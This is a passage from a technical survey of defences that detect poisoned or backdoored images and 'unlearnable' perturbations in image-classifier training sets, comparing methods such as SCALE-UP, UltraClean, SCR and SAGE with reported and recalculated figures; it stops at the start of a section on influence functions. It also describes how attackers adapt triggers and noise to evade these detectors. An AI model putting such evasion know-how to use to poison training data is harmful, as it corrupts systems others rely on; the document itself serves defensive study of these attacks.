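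The first stage of training lasts only two passes through the data, which is enough for the model to assign more than 90% of the poisons to the attacker's class. It uses no augmentation, because augmentation would hinder the backdoor. Training on rotated images could also teach the model to recognise the trigger at any angle, and rotation would then no longer expose the poisons.

### Dividing the training set into three

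Chen and colleagues rank the training images by score. They treat the lowest 20% (10,000 images on CIFAR-10) as clean, the highest 5% (2,500) as poisoned, and the other 75% (37,500) as uncertain. In most tests, nearly 100% of the images in the clean group were clean and nearly 100% of those in the poisoned group were poisoned.

The second figure depends on a high poison rate. In most of the attacks, 4,500 images were poisoned, or 10% of those outside the target class. A group of 2,500 can hold at most 56% of them, so recall was low even when precision was perfect. In a clean-label attack, only 500 images were poisoned, or 10% of the target class, so precision could not exceed 20%. The same limit applies to any attack with a 1% poison rate.

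The clean group is the more useful result. It sometimes contained about five poisons, whereas a random selection of 10,000 images would have contained about 900. It could therefore supply the clean reference images that other detectors need. If a defender drew 100 images at random from a clean group with five poisons, the chance of including a poison would be about 5%.

The split was less reliable with other networks. These are the results for BadNets on CIFAR-10:

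| Network | Number of features | Clean group that was clean | Poisoned group that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 512 | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 100% | 9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 8,832 | 99.9% | 21% |

With ResNet-50, the poisoned group was no better than a random selection from the dataset, 9% of which was poisoned. Chen and colleagues suspect that squared distance works badly when there are many features. Four networks are too few to confirm this, but a defender could easily pick an unsuitable network without knowing it.

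The final defence tolerates such mistakes because it does not simply delete the flagged images. One version starts with the backdoored model and alternates between unlearning the poisoned group and relearning the clean group. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 0.3% and left accuracy at about 92.4%. Another version trains a new model, using the clean group's labels to learn features. It reached 91.7% accuracy with a 1.2% attack success rate. Even with ResNet-50, unlearning cut attack success from 100% to zero and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The low attack success rates are therefore weak evidence that the detector finds poisoned images.

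Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues replaced FCT with scores from three earlier defences but kept the three-way split and the unlearning step. Two of these scores failed against BadNets, Blend and a clean-label attack. The third mostly worked, but Blend still succeeded 24.7% of the time. With FCT, each of the four attacks in the comparison succeeded less than 0.5% of the time.

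### Which transformations expose the trigger

Chen and colleagues tried all 36 ordered pairs of six operations: rotating, shifting, flipping, cropping, blurring and erasing a random rectangle. For BadNets and Blend, the choice usually made little difference, and with most pairs the group labelled as poisoned contained only poisoned samples. Flipping twice failed because it returns the original image. Pairs that ended with erasing did somewhat worse, probably because a random rectangle often misses the trigger.

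Work on disarming triggers also favours operations that move or resize them. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) found that backdoors are sensitive to differences between the trigger in training and at test time. It recommends spatial transformations because they can change both a trigger's position and its appearance. Of the transformations *Lite-BD* (2026) compared, shrinking an image and enlarging it again disrupted triggers most effectively. Both papers transform the inputs to a trained model to stop the backdoor from activating, so they don't show how well the same operations would separate poisoned training samples from clean ones.

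### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, look for predictions that change unusually little. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping each result at the maximum brightness, and count how many of the five copies keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (number of copies with the same predicted label as x) / (number of copies)

SCALE-UP flags an image if its scaled prediction consistency (SPC) exceeds a threshold. The method needs only the predicted labels, so a customer could use it on a model owned by someone else. Guo and colleagues designed it to screen inputs to a finished model, but a defender can also apply it to training samples.

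Across six attacks, SCALE-UP's average AUC was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 90.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The frequency detector averaged 74.5% on CIFAR-10 in the same comparison, but half the test images had added noise, which again puts that detector at a disadvantage.

The stability comes from the backdoor, not just the trigger's appearance. When Guo and colleagues gave the same images to a model without a backdoor, brightening reduced its confidence on both clean and triggered images. The backdoored model's confidence stayed fairly steady only on the triggered images.

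Guo and colleagues also offer a proof, but it covers a narrow case. They model the network as a kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the training labels and giving more weight to similar training images. Under some further assumptions, the model still assigns the attacker's label to a brightened poison as the number of poisons approaches the number of clean images. That would be a poison rate of 50%, but their main experiments used rates of 5–10%.

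Guo and colleagues also tested BadNets at much lower poison rates. At 0.4%, the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time, but AUC was still above 95% for triggered images that fooled the model and above 80% for all triggered images. They nevertheless warn that detection could get much worse when a backdoor is weak.

### One patch under two transformations

The same poison can be fragile under rotation and stable under brightening. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger, a small black-and-white checkerboard, to the bottom right corner of a photograph of a cat and labels the photograph "aeroplane". Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and any value that would exceed 1 becomes 1.

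| Part of the image | Original values | Multiplied by 3 | Multiplied by 5 | Multiplied by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Dark fur, light fur, wall | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.9, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

By the last column, the cat has disappeared into a white background, but the checkerboard is unchanged. A model that relies on the checkerboard will probably label all five copies "aeroplane", for an SPC of 1. A clean photograph of the cat has no checkerboard. If the model recognised the cat only in the first of its five copies, SPC would be 0.2.

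Turning the original photograph upside down keeps every pixel's value but moves the checkerboard to the top left corner, where it never appeared during training. The cat is still somewhat recognisable. The poisoned sample therefore loses the feature that determined its label, while a clean photograph of a cat keeps most of the features that identify it as a cat.

Poisoned samples generally look stable when a transformation spares the trigger and damages the rest of the image, and fragile when it damages the trigger and spares the rest. The example is unusually neat because multiplying the pixel values leaves a black-and-white trigger unchanged. The trigger doesn't have to be preserved exactly, though. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues used a square of random pixel values, which brightening does change, and the model still recognised it.

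Their tests also show the direction reversing for a single attack. They replaced brightening with random noise of increasing strength and kept the rest of the method, including the use of some clean images for comparison. These are the AUC figures on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Brightening | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.1% | 93.9% |
| WaNet | 92.5% | 43.2% |
| ISSBA | 94.5% | 44.4% |

ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image. An AUC below 50% means the poisons tended to keep their labels less often than clean images did. WaNet and ISSBA poisons therefore tended to keep their labels clearly more often than clean images after brightening, but slightly less often after noise was added. Guo and colleagues suggest that faint triggers spread over the whole image are less robust to noise.

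A trigger that withstands one transformation may still respond to another. ShrinkPad, an earlier defence, shrinks each image and pads it back to its original size. Its AUC was 95.1% on BadNets but only 63.1% on a version of the attack designed to work when the trigger's position and appearance vary. SCALE-UP had an AUC of about 97% on both.

Several other methods look for stable predictions. STRIP, as Huang, Ma and colleagues describe it, mixes an image with several clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In Guo and colleagues' tests, STRIP had an AUC of 98.9% on BadNets but 47.5% on WaNet. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) found that most BadNets and Blend poisons kept their predictions even under perturbations calculated to disturb the model.

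### Adding noise and removing it

*RPP* measures stability under random noise using the model's predicted probabilities instead of its labels. For each noisy copy, it finds the class whose probability changed most, then averages these changes over J copies:

score(x) = (1/J) Σ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

Here pₖ is the probability of class k and εⱼ is the noise added to copy j. RPP flags samples with low scores, on the grounds that a trigger must be robust to work reliably, so it should withstand simple changes such as noise or blurring.

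Zhao and Lao (2023), in *UltraClean*, start from nearly the opposite premise. They regard a trigger as a kind of noise, which a denoising filter should disturb more than it disturbs an ordinary picture. UltraClean makes two denoised copies of each training image. One replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar, and the other replaces it with the median of its neighbours. The score adds up the changes in the predicted probabilities:

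s(x) = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁

where v, v₁ and v₂ are the model's probabilities for the original and the two copies. Poisons should have high scores. Zhao and Lao found that comparing the images pixel by pixel did not separate poisons reliably, and they argue that the network makes the difference clearer by amplifying small disturbances as they pass through its layers.

Which of the two premises holds can depend on the trigger. A 3×3 median filter erases a trigger made of a single white pixel with eight dark neighbours, because it turns the pixel dark, but it leaves the middle of a large white square unchanged. A smooth trigger might also survive denoising, because it contains little of the fine detail that the filters remove.

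On dirty-label attacks against CIFAR-10, UltraClean found an average of 97.78% of the poisons by removing the 30% of images with the highest scores. Removing 30% at random would have caught about 30% of the poisons, so the score is clearly informative, but this method discards 15,000 of the 50,000 images. About 3% of the discarded images would be poisons at a 1% poison rate, and about 33% at a 10% rate.

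### Clean samples that behave like poisons

Many clean images are naturally stable under a given transformation or sensitive to it. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so its features may change a lot even though the image is clean. Denoising can similarly blur the fine texture of grass or fur.

Guo and colleagues found that brightened clean images kept their predicted labels much more often in some classes than in others. To correct for this, they collected 100 clean images per class and adjusted each new score for what is normal in the predicted class. This raised average AUC only from 92.8% to 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.5% to 90.9% on Tiny ImageNet, so differences between classes seem to explain only a small part of the errors.

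Guo and colleagues also report that SCALE-UP can fail on simple datasets such as GTSRB (traffic signs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They suspect that models overfit the clean images in these datasets as well as the poisons. The reason may be simpler for MNIST, whose digits are mostly pure white on pure black, so multiplying the pixel values hardly changes them, as with the checkerboard.

*RPP* tested SCALE-UP against BadNets on unbalanced MNIST data. One class was larger than each of the other nine, and the attacker relabelled images from the small classes as the large one. The table gives the size of the large class relative to each small class. The class shares and the precision at a 1% poison rate are calculated from the set-up and the reported error rates.

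| Relative size of the large class | Its share of the data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18% | 98.9% | 17.5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 53% | 100% | 56.8% | 1.7% |
| 100 times | 92% | 100% | 84.3% | 1.2% |
| 200 times | 96% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even in the first row, about 19 of every 20 flagged images would be clean. The SCALE-UP paper had already warned about MNIST, so this result probably doesn't represent the method's performance on colour photographs.

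*RPP* attributes the decline to statistics and thresholds that depend on the whole dataset, which a large class can dominate. The first three rows suggest more specifically that SCALE-UP flagged nearly every image in the large class, since their false positive rates are close to that class's share of the data. A model trained mostly on one class may well predict that class whenever an image becomes hard to recognise, so clean members of the class would keep their label however bright they became. This does not explain the last row, where the detector flagged almost nothing.

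### Setting a threshold without known poisons

AUC does not depend on a threshold, but a defender has to choose one. This is easy with known poisons, but the threshold may fit only the attack that produced them. With five copies, SCALE-UP's score has only six possible values. If every known poison scores 1, a threshold of 0.9 looks ideal, but it would miss poisons with a fainter trigger whose predicted label changes in the brightest copy, giving them a score of 0.8.

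Flagging a fixed share of the data avoids this problem but assumes that the data is poisoned. On a clean dataset of 50,000 images, the setting used by Chen and colleagues would still flag 2,500 images, and the one used by Zhao and Lao would flag 15,000.

*RPP* uses conformal prediction to set its threshold from clean images alone. The defender scores a clean calibration set and picks a threshold that only a small share of the scores, perhaps 5%, fall below. If the calibration images resemble the rest of the data, about 5% of the clean training samples will fall below it too, whatever the attack. This controls the false positive rate but does not ensure high recall. At a 1% poison rate, flagging 5% of the clean samples limits precision to at most about 17%.

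The false positive rate may rise if the model has trained on the samples under inspection but not on the calibration images. Models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so clean training samples may be more stable than the calibration images. RPP trains its model only briefly, which should limit the effect.

### Attackers who know about the test

Guo and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how SCALE-UP worked and trained the model to stop giving brightened poisons the attacker's label. SCALE-UP's AUC fell to 46.7%, slightly worse than guessing. They report that a small amount of random noise sharply reduced this backdoor's success rate but had little effect on an ordinary backdoor, so a defender could add noise to every input.

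A defender might be able to use the same fragility to detect poisoned samples by also looking for samples that respond unusually strongly to noise. But each extra test adds false positives, so two tests that each flag 5% of clean samples could together flag up to 10%. In this experiment, the attacker also changed the training objective, which someone who only supplies data cannot do directly.

Attackers can also make a trigger robust to movement. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* proposes strengthening attacks by varying the trigger during training, so the backdoor depends less on one position and appearance. That would probably weaken a score based on rotation, since Chen and colleagues' method relies on the model overfitting a fixed trigger.

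Chen and colleagues argue that their defence can still work when attackers poison fewer samples, because it tolerates clean images in the poisoned group. At a 5% poison rate, both versions of the defence reduced average attack success to between 2% and 3%. The researchers did not test lower rates across all the attacks, although the clean-label attacks in their main tests poisoned only 1% of the dataset.

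### Comparing samples with clean references

SCR, the clean-reference detector, involves no transformation to choose. For a sample with features h, Yang and colleagues find the mixture of clean images from the same class that best reproduces those features, then subtract it:

r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ

The hⱼ are the features of the clean images. The weights αⱼ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The remainder r excludes whatever the clean images can explain and should contain the effect of any trigger.

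An unusual clean image can also leave a large remainder, so SCR looks for a direction that many remainders in a class share, as they would if the same trigger had shifted them all. It then checks whether the shared shift in any class is much stronger than in the others. In such a class, it flags samples that lie far along the shared direction, using a threshold based on the clean images.

Replacing the direction with the size of the remainder cut average recall on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 70.2%. Removing the comparison between classes raised the average false positive rate from below 2% to between 47% and 63% on the three datasets. The procedure fits the shared direction to the samples under inspection, so even in a clean class it can pick up chance patterns that the separate clean images do not show.

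Yang and colleagues compared SCR with PSBD, which randomly switches off parts of the network, instead of altering the image, and measures how the predictions shift. On CIFAR-10, PSBD caught every BadNets poison but also flagged 11.3% of the clean images, so its precision was about 8%, compared with 49% for SCR. On two clean-label attacks, PSBD found only 0.2% and 2.6% of the poisons, while SCR found all of them. The comparison did not include SCALE-UP, UltraClean or the method of Chen and colleagues.

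There have to be enough clean images to represent normal variation. When Yang and colleagues used only the most similar clean image instead of a mixture, recall on CIFAR-10 fell to 18.1%. SCR also assumes that the attacker targets one class, because it finds that class by comparing it with the others. If an attacker targeted many classes at once, none might stand out. Yang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

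## When augmentation erases a faint poison

SCR compares samples without augmenting them. A detector that uses augmented copies works only if the poison survives the augmentation, which may erase a faint poison spread over the whole image. Such poisons often change each pixel by no more than 8 brightness levels out of 255, which people rarely notice.

Suppose an attacker raises or lowers every pixel by 8 levels at random, and a defender then halves the image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. The photograph looks much the same because neighbouring pixels were already similar. But most of the attacker's changes partly or wholly cancel out, and their average size falls from 8 levels to 3. If the attacker had raised or lowered whole blocks of 8×8 pixels instead, the same resizing would have left the full 8-level change in place.

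JPEG compression can also weaken a poison. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examines poisons aimed at textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new object from a few pictures. The poisons' changes to pixel values tended to be near the attacker's limit in either direction before compression, but clustered around zero afterwards.

Cropping and flipping move a poison without weakening it. If the detector looks for a pattern at fixed positions, this can harm detection as much as weakening the poison would.

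### Datasets that models cannot learn from

People who don't want others to train models on their photographs can add faint perturbations that make the photographs "unlearnable". The labels stay correct, but a model trained on the altered photographs performs badly on ordinary ones. A well-known method, error-minimising noise, solves

min over θ, min over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here f_θ is a model with parameters θ, L is its error on the label y, δ is the perturbation and ε is its maximum size. The noise makes the labels so easy to predict that training does little to make the model learn what the photographs show.

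Zhu, Yu and Gao trained a network on CIFAR-10 with this noise (*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, 2023). The network classified 99.99% of held-out images correctly when they contained the noise, but only 10.02% of clean images, about the same as guessing. A developer who tests the model on held-out images from the same poisoned dataset would see nothing wrong.

Some augmentations remove the effect and others barely change it. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on clean images after training on images with error-minimising noise. Accuracy was 24.2% without a defence and 22.9% with cutout, which leaves the noise intact outside the blanked-out area. A defence based on greyscale conversion and JPEG compression raised it to 82.8%, while training on clean data with the same defence gave 82.7%. The defence seems to have removed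 the harm completely, although it also lowered the accuracy from training on clean data by about 12 percentage points.

### Fitting a network that is too simple for photographs

Zhu, Yu and Gao's first test trains a very simple network on the whole dataset and flags it if training accuracy exceeds 70%. A linear model can't fit most collections of photographs well, and it reached only 46.5% on clean CIFAR-10. If a linear model fits a dataset almost perfectly, the labels must be predictable from something much simpler than the objects in the pictures.

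The simplest case is a poison that adds the same random pattern to every image of a class. For class k, let v_k be a list of d numbers, each +ε or −ε. A linear model can use the patterns themselves as its weights, so an image x of class y gets this score for class k:

⟨v_k, x + v_y⟩ = ⟨v_k, x⟩ + ⟨v_k, v_y⟩

The brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With ε at 8/255, the last term is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.0, for the correct class. For any other class, it is close to zero, because agreements and disagreements between two random patterns roughly cancel. The photograph's contribution, ⟨v_k, x⟩, is usually too small to change the result. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's experiment, this model classified 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned training images correctly.

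They also prove that, for N images in C classes, a linear model can classify such a dataset perfectly with a probability of at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

For CIFAR-10, this expression is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same N, C and ε, it becomes positive only once images reach about 290 pixels square. The evidence for small images comes from the experiments.

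### Why crops and flips defeat the linear model

Developers normally crop and flip images at random during training, and Zhu, Yu and Gao found that this can easily stop a linear model from fitting the poison. They don't analyse the cause, but the scores above suggest one. Flipping an image also flips the pattern in it, so the weights v_y are applied to a mirror image of v_y, and the last term drops from 3.0 to nearly zero.

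A linear model could add the mirrored pattern to its weights, but it would also need to add the pattern shifted to match every crop. The usual crop for CIFAR-10 shifts an image by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 81 positions, or 162 with flips. Weights that combined all 162 patterns would still respond to each one, but interference from the photographs would be roughly √162, or 13, times as strong as with a single pattern.

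A two-layer network can avoid this by using separate hidden units for different positions and ignoring weak responses. Zhu, Yu and Gao gave their network as many hidden units as the image has values. They report that a third layer makes the network so flexible that it also fits clean photographs well, and the difference between clean and poisoned datasets largely disappears.

The table shows training accuracy on CIFAR-10. The block pattern divides each image into 16 regions and shifts each region as a whole. RobustEM is a form of error-minimising noise designed to withstand stronger defences. Strong augmentation combines random resizing and cropping, flips, colour changes and greyscale.

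| Dataset | Linear, no augmentation | Two layers, crops and flips | Two layers, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.5% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| Block pattern | 99.9% | 100.0% | 35.2% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 99.8% | 27.3% |
| RobustEM | 78.5% | 99.4% | 27.3% |

With strong augmentation, two of the three poisoned datasets looked just like the clean one. Only the block pattern left a visible difference, perhaps because large uniform regions survive resizing better than fine noise does.

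The poison was still harmful, however. A larger network trained on images with error-minimising noise, using the same strong augmentation, reached only 76% accuracy on clean images. That is far better than 10%, but a similar network reaches about 94% with ordinary training on clean data. A defender who runs the test with strong augmentation could pass a dataset that still does substantial damage. It is safer to run the test first and add the augmentation afterwards, as PatchSearch does by searching before it applies i-CutMix.

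The linear test also misses some effective poisons even without augmentation. One attack, AR, calculates each pixel's noise from its neighbours' noise. A linear model fits 47.0% of AR data, no better than it fits clean data, while the two-layer network fits 96.8%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues confirmed the linear result and found almost no relationship between how well a linear model fits a poisoned dataset and how badly the dataset harms a deep network. Their own attack reduces a deep network to guessing, but the linear test catches it easily because a linear model fits 99.9% of the poisoned data.

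False alarms are harder to judge because only three clean datasets were tested. Neither simple network flagged any of them at the 70% threshold, but a test that wrongly flags 60% of clean datasets would still flag none of the three about 6% of the time. A fixed threshold would also cause false alarms on easy data. A linear model can correctly classify about 90% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, so the test would flag that dataset even when it was clean.

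### Shifting the brightness to expose the poison

Zhu, Yu and Gao's other test uses a transformation that the poison withstands better than the photographs do. The defender adds 0.5 to every pixel value in the training images, or subtracts 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The defender then trains an ordinary deep network on the shifted images and tests it on unshifted held-out images from the same dataset. If accuracy is above 70%, the defender treats the dataset as poisoned.

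The shift is about 16 times as large as the poison, but it is the same at every pixel. Two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.30 and 0.33 become 0.80 and 0.83, so they still differ by 0.03. The poison consists largely of such differences. Natural photographs contain them too, but what the network learns about objects from very bright or very dark images apparently doesn't carry over well to ordinary ones. Zhu, Yu and Gao describe this as destroying the original features. That is strictly true only if the software cuts off values below 0 or above 1, because otherwise subtracting the shift would restore the image exactly.

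These are the accuracies on held-out images:

| Dataset | CIFAR-10, −0.5 | CIFAR-10, +0.5 | Tiny ImageNet, −0.5 | Tiny ImageNet, +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.1% | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.3% |
| Block pattern | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 97.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| RobustEM | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.4% | 68.6% |

In the table, the test misses only RobustEM on Tiny ImageNet with the positive shift. The size of the shift also matters. At +0.2, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 was 75.7%, so the test would have flagged clean data as poisoned.

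Random resizing and colour changes hid error-minimising noise from the two-layer network, but a uniform change in brightness made the same noise stand out. A defender can't predict the effect from how drastic the augmentation looks, since shifting brightness by half its range alters a picture far more visibly than flipping it.

The two tests also miss different poisons. Zhu, Yu and Gao state that the two-layer network and the negative shift each detect every poison, but their appendix lists an exception for each. An attack called CP scored 56.9% with the two-layer network, about the same as clean data, but 81.3% with the negative shift. CUDA, which applies a different filter to each class's images instead of adding small noise, scored 80.4% with the two-layer network and only 13.6% with the shift. A defender who ran both tests would have caught all 18 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10.

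### From a suspicious dataset to individual poisons

Both tests judge whole datasets and don't list the poisons. They also need a large share of the data to be poisoned. If the network classifies nearly all poisoned images correctly and about 49% of clean ones, held-out accuracy at poison rate p should be roughly

100p + 49(1 − p) percent

The expected accuracy reaches 70% when the poison rate p is about 41%. In Zhu, Yu and Gao's experiments, the negative shift flagged all five poisons they tried at a 60% poison rate, two at 40% and one at 20%. At the 1% rates common in backdoor research, the expected accuracy is 49.5%, which is indistinguishable from that of clean data.

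Poisoning a small share of a dataset can still do serious damage if the poisons are concentrated in one class. Zhu, Miao and colleagues added error-minimising noise only to the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the dataset. Accuracy on clean aeroplanes fell from 95.9% to 2.2%, while the other classes were unaffected. The formula predicts a held-out accuracy of about 54%, so the test would not flag this dataset. Measuring accuracy per class might reveal the problem, because the aeroplanes should score far higher than the other classes.

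In *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) try to find the individual poisons. They train a classifier briefly on a random half of the data and test it on the other half. Networks learn these poisons faster than clean images, so an image that the classifier gets wrong is probably clean. The method moves these images into duplicate classes, such as "clean dog" alongside "dog", and trains again. The classifier then tends to put other clean images in the duplicate classes too, while the poisons stay in the original ones.

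On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, the detector's accuracy was 98.1% at an 80% poison rate and 83.3% at 20%, where flagging nothing would score 80%. The published error rates seem to be misdefined. They match the reported accuracy only if they are shares of the flagged and unflagged images, not of the clean and poisoned ones. On that reading, recall was about 97% at a 60% poison rate, 72% at 40% and 17% at 20%. Against AR, the detector flagged either almost nothing or almost everything.

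Yu and colleagues also tested TeCo, which checks how consistently a model's predictions withstand different kinds of image corruption. TeCo works well on backdoors, but its average accuracy on unlearnable examples was 50.4%, no better than guessing. They suggest this is because an unlearnable example, unlike a backdoor trigger, doesn't have to change the predicted class. Its noise already points to the correct label, so a corruption that removes the noise may leave the prediction unchanged.

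### A traffic-sign detector trained on the attack itself

A defender who knows how the attacker makes the noise can produce labelled examples and train an ordinary classifier on them. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong did this with German traffic signs in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They added error-minimising noise to half of 39,209 training images and half of 12,630 test images, then trained a small network with two convolutional layers to separate poisoned from clean images.

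| Maximum change per pixel | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| 16 levels | 99.97% |
| 8 levels | 99.66% |
| 4 levels | 99.11% |

A small network can recognise noise that people can't see. But every image of a given class had the same noise, so there were only 43 patterns, and the test images presumably contained the same ones. A detector that had memorised those patterns would do just as well. The experiment doesn't test noise that differs from image to image, noise generated with another network, or any other attack.

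If errors were equally common among clean and poisoned images, the false positive rate at 4 levels would be 0.89%. At a 1% poison rate, nearly half of the flagged images would be clean. At 16 levels, the same calculation gives about 3%.

The attack hardly works on a half-poisoned dataset. At 16 levels, it reduced a sign classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to about 10% when all the training images were poisoned, but accuracy stayed above 90% when 5% of them were clean. The aeroplane result is consistent with this, because the model had no clean aeroplanes to learn from. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the dataset contains no clean images to train a detector on. The defender would then have to train the detector on signs from elsewhere, and Hapuarachchi and colleagues did not test whether it would transfer.

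They also did not run the detector on augmented images, but their work on repairing the classifier suggests that the detector might find little left to detect in greyscale copies. Converting the training images to greyscale raised the classifier's accuracy from 22.4% to 99.6% at 8 levels and from 52.1% to 99.9% at 4. Greyscale replaces a pixel's three colour values with one, so noise that raises red and lowers blue partly cancels.

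### Comparing samples with a few confirmed poisons

SAGE, the similarity-based detector from Han and colleagues, doesn't need to know the attack. Its 22 checked images on CIFAR-10 are two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. For a new image i with features zᵢ, SAGE calculates

gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))

where j runs over the checked images and gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two sets of features, and a larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. The result is a weighted share of poisons among the references, and SAGE removes the image if that share is at least 0.5.

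With 20 clean references and two poisons, an image has to be similar enough to the poisons for each to carry ten times the average weight of a clean reference. If the image is equally similar to all the clean references, its similarity to the poisons has to be higher by ln(10)/τ. Han and colleagues report a τ of about 13 in one experiment and 3.5 in another that seems to use the same settings. These values give required gaps of 0.18 and 0.65, so it isn't clear how close the match has to be in practice.

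The features come from a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. During training, the network predicts the classes of some images from their similarity to others, using the same formula with class labels in place of the poison labels. This trains the network for the kind of comparison it will later make, without using any poisoned samples.

The main tests used three attacks that make a model misclassify one particular photograph, the target, without adding a trigger to it. Feature collision moves the poisons' features towards those of the target, as in the dog-and-bird example. Bullseye polytope surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. Gradient matching is the method behind Witches' Brew. The ranges below cover tests with 500 poisons each, in which pixels could change by at most 8, 16 or 22 levels. Deep k-NN, an older detection method, flags images whose labels differ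 from those of their neighbours.

| Attack | Poisons found by SAGE | Clean images removed by SAGE | Poisons found by Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 490–497 | 272–506 | 34–115 |
| Bullseye polytope | 496–500 | 336–358 | 65–219 |
| Gradient matching | 480–496 | 331–417 | 19–56 |

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every setting and removed less than 2% of the dataset. No attack then succeeded more than 5% of the time. With gradient matching, the retrained models were about five percentage points less accurate than the undefended one. The missing images are unlikely to be the reason, because accuracy fell just as much after Deep k-NN removed only 205 images. Something else about the retraining probably differed.

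On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found an average of 126 of 250 bullseye polytope poisons and removed 61 clean images. The number of classes may be one reason it missed so many poisons. Two clean references for each of the 200 classes would make 400, and if there were still only two confirmed poisons, each would need 200 times the average weight of a clean reference. That would lead to more missed poisons and fewer false alarms, which matches the results. Tiny ImageNet pictures are also twice as wide and high as those the feature network trained on. If the software shrank them to fit, averaging would have weakened the poison before SAGE made any comparisons.

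### Why the clean examples should cover every class

Han and colleagues also compared class-balanced clean references with clean references drawn at random. Balanced references produced about 180–220 false alarms, and random ones about 1,500–2,200. Two confirmed poisons were enough to find most of the others with balanced references, while about five were needed with random ones. If SAGE finds 490 poisons, precision is around 70% with balanced references and between 18% and 25% with random ones. The false alarm counts for balanced references are lower than the 272–506 in the main tests, and Han and colleagues don't explain the difference.

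The confirmed poisons come from one class, such as birds, and still look like birds. If the references include no clean birds, the closest match for an ordinary bird may well be a poisoned one. A random selection of 20 clean images from ten equally large classes would include no birds about 12% of the time. Checking two clean bird images is therefore likely to help more than checking many more truck images.

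### Making copies of the confirmed poisons

A defender with only two confirmed poisons might want to add augmented copies of them to the references. No study seems to have tested this. Han and colleagues used crops and flips to train the feature network but left the confirmed poisons unaltered for the comparison.

Crops and flips would probably add little, because the network's training encourages it to give such copies nearly the same features as the original. They could still do harm by changing the ratio of poisoned to clean references in the formula. Ten near-identical versions of each poison would make 20 poisoned references against 20 clean ones. An image would then not need to be much closer to the poisons than to the clean references, and many ordinary birds might cross the threshold. Copying the clean references equally often would restore the ratio, but if every copy had the same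 features as its original, the scores would be the same as without any copies.

Blurring, shrinking or compressing the poisons could be worse. If the operation removes the perturbation, the copy is effectively a clean bird labelled "poison", and other clean birds will resemble it. Copies could help if some of the attacker's images had already gone through the same operation, for example because a website had compressed them. The defender would then be adding correct knowledge of how the images reached the dataset, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Han and colleagues did not test mislabelled references, so it is unclear how many bad copies SAGE could tolerate.

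A defender could check an operation in advance by simulating an attack, which provides both the clean image x and the perturbation δ. For an operation A, the share of the perturbation that remains is

‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

A value near zero means the operation has erased the poison. A high value doesn't guarantee the copies will be useful, because a flip scores exactly 1 and still defeats the linear test. The defender would also need to measure recall on unaltered poisons and false alarms on clean images, with and without the copies among the references.

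## Comparing influence before and after a transformation

Blurring or compressing a training sample can erase a faint poison before a detector examines it. Influence-based detectors avoid this by transforming a test example instead, then recalculating how much each training sample contributed to the model's prediction on it. The training samples stay unchanged, so they don't pick up augmentation artefacts either. However, the defender usually needs a test example on which the attack has worked.

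### Estimating what one training sample contributed

The direct way to measure a sample's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. For 50,000 samples, that means 50,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this older statistical technique to machine learning. For a training sample z and a test example t, the score is

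S(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example, and its gradient ∇L lists how fast that error changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, and it describes how sharply that average rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The right-hand gradient gives the direction in which z pushes the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the parameters, and the left-hand gradient converts that change into a change in the error on t.

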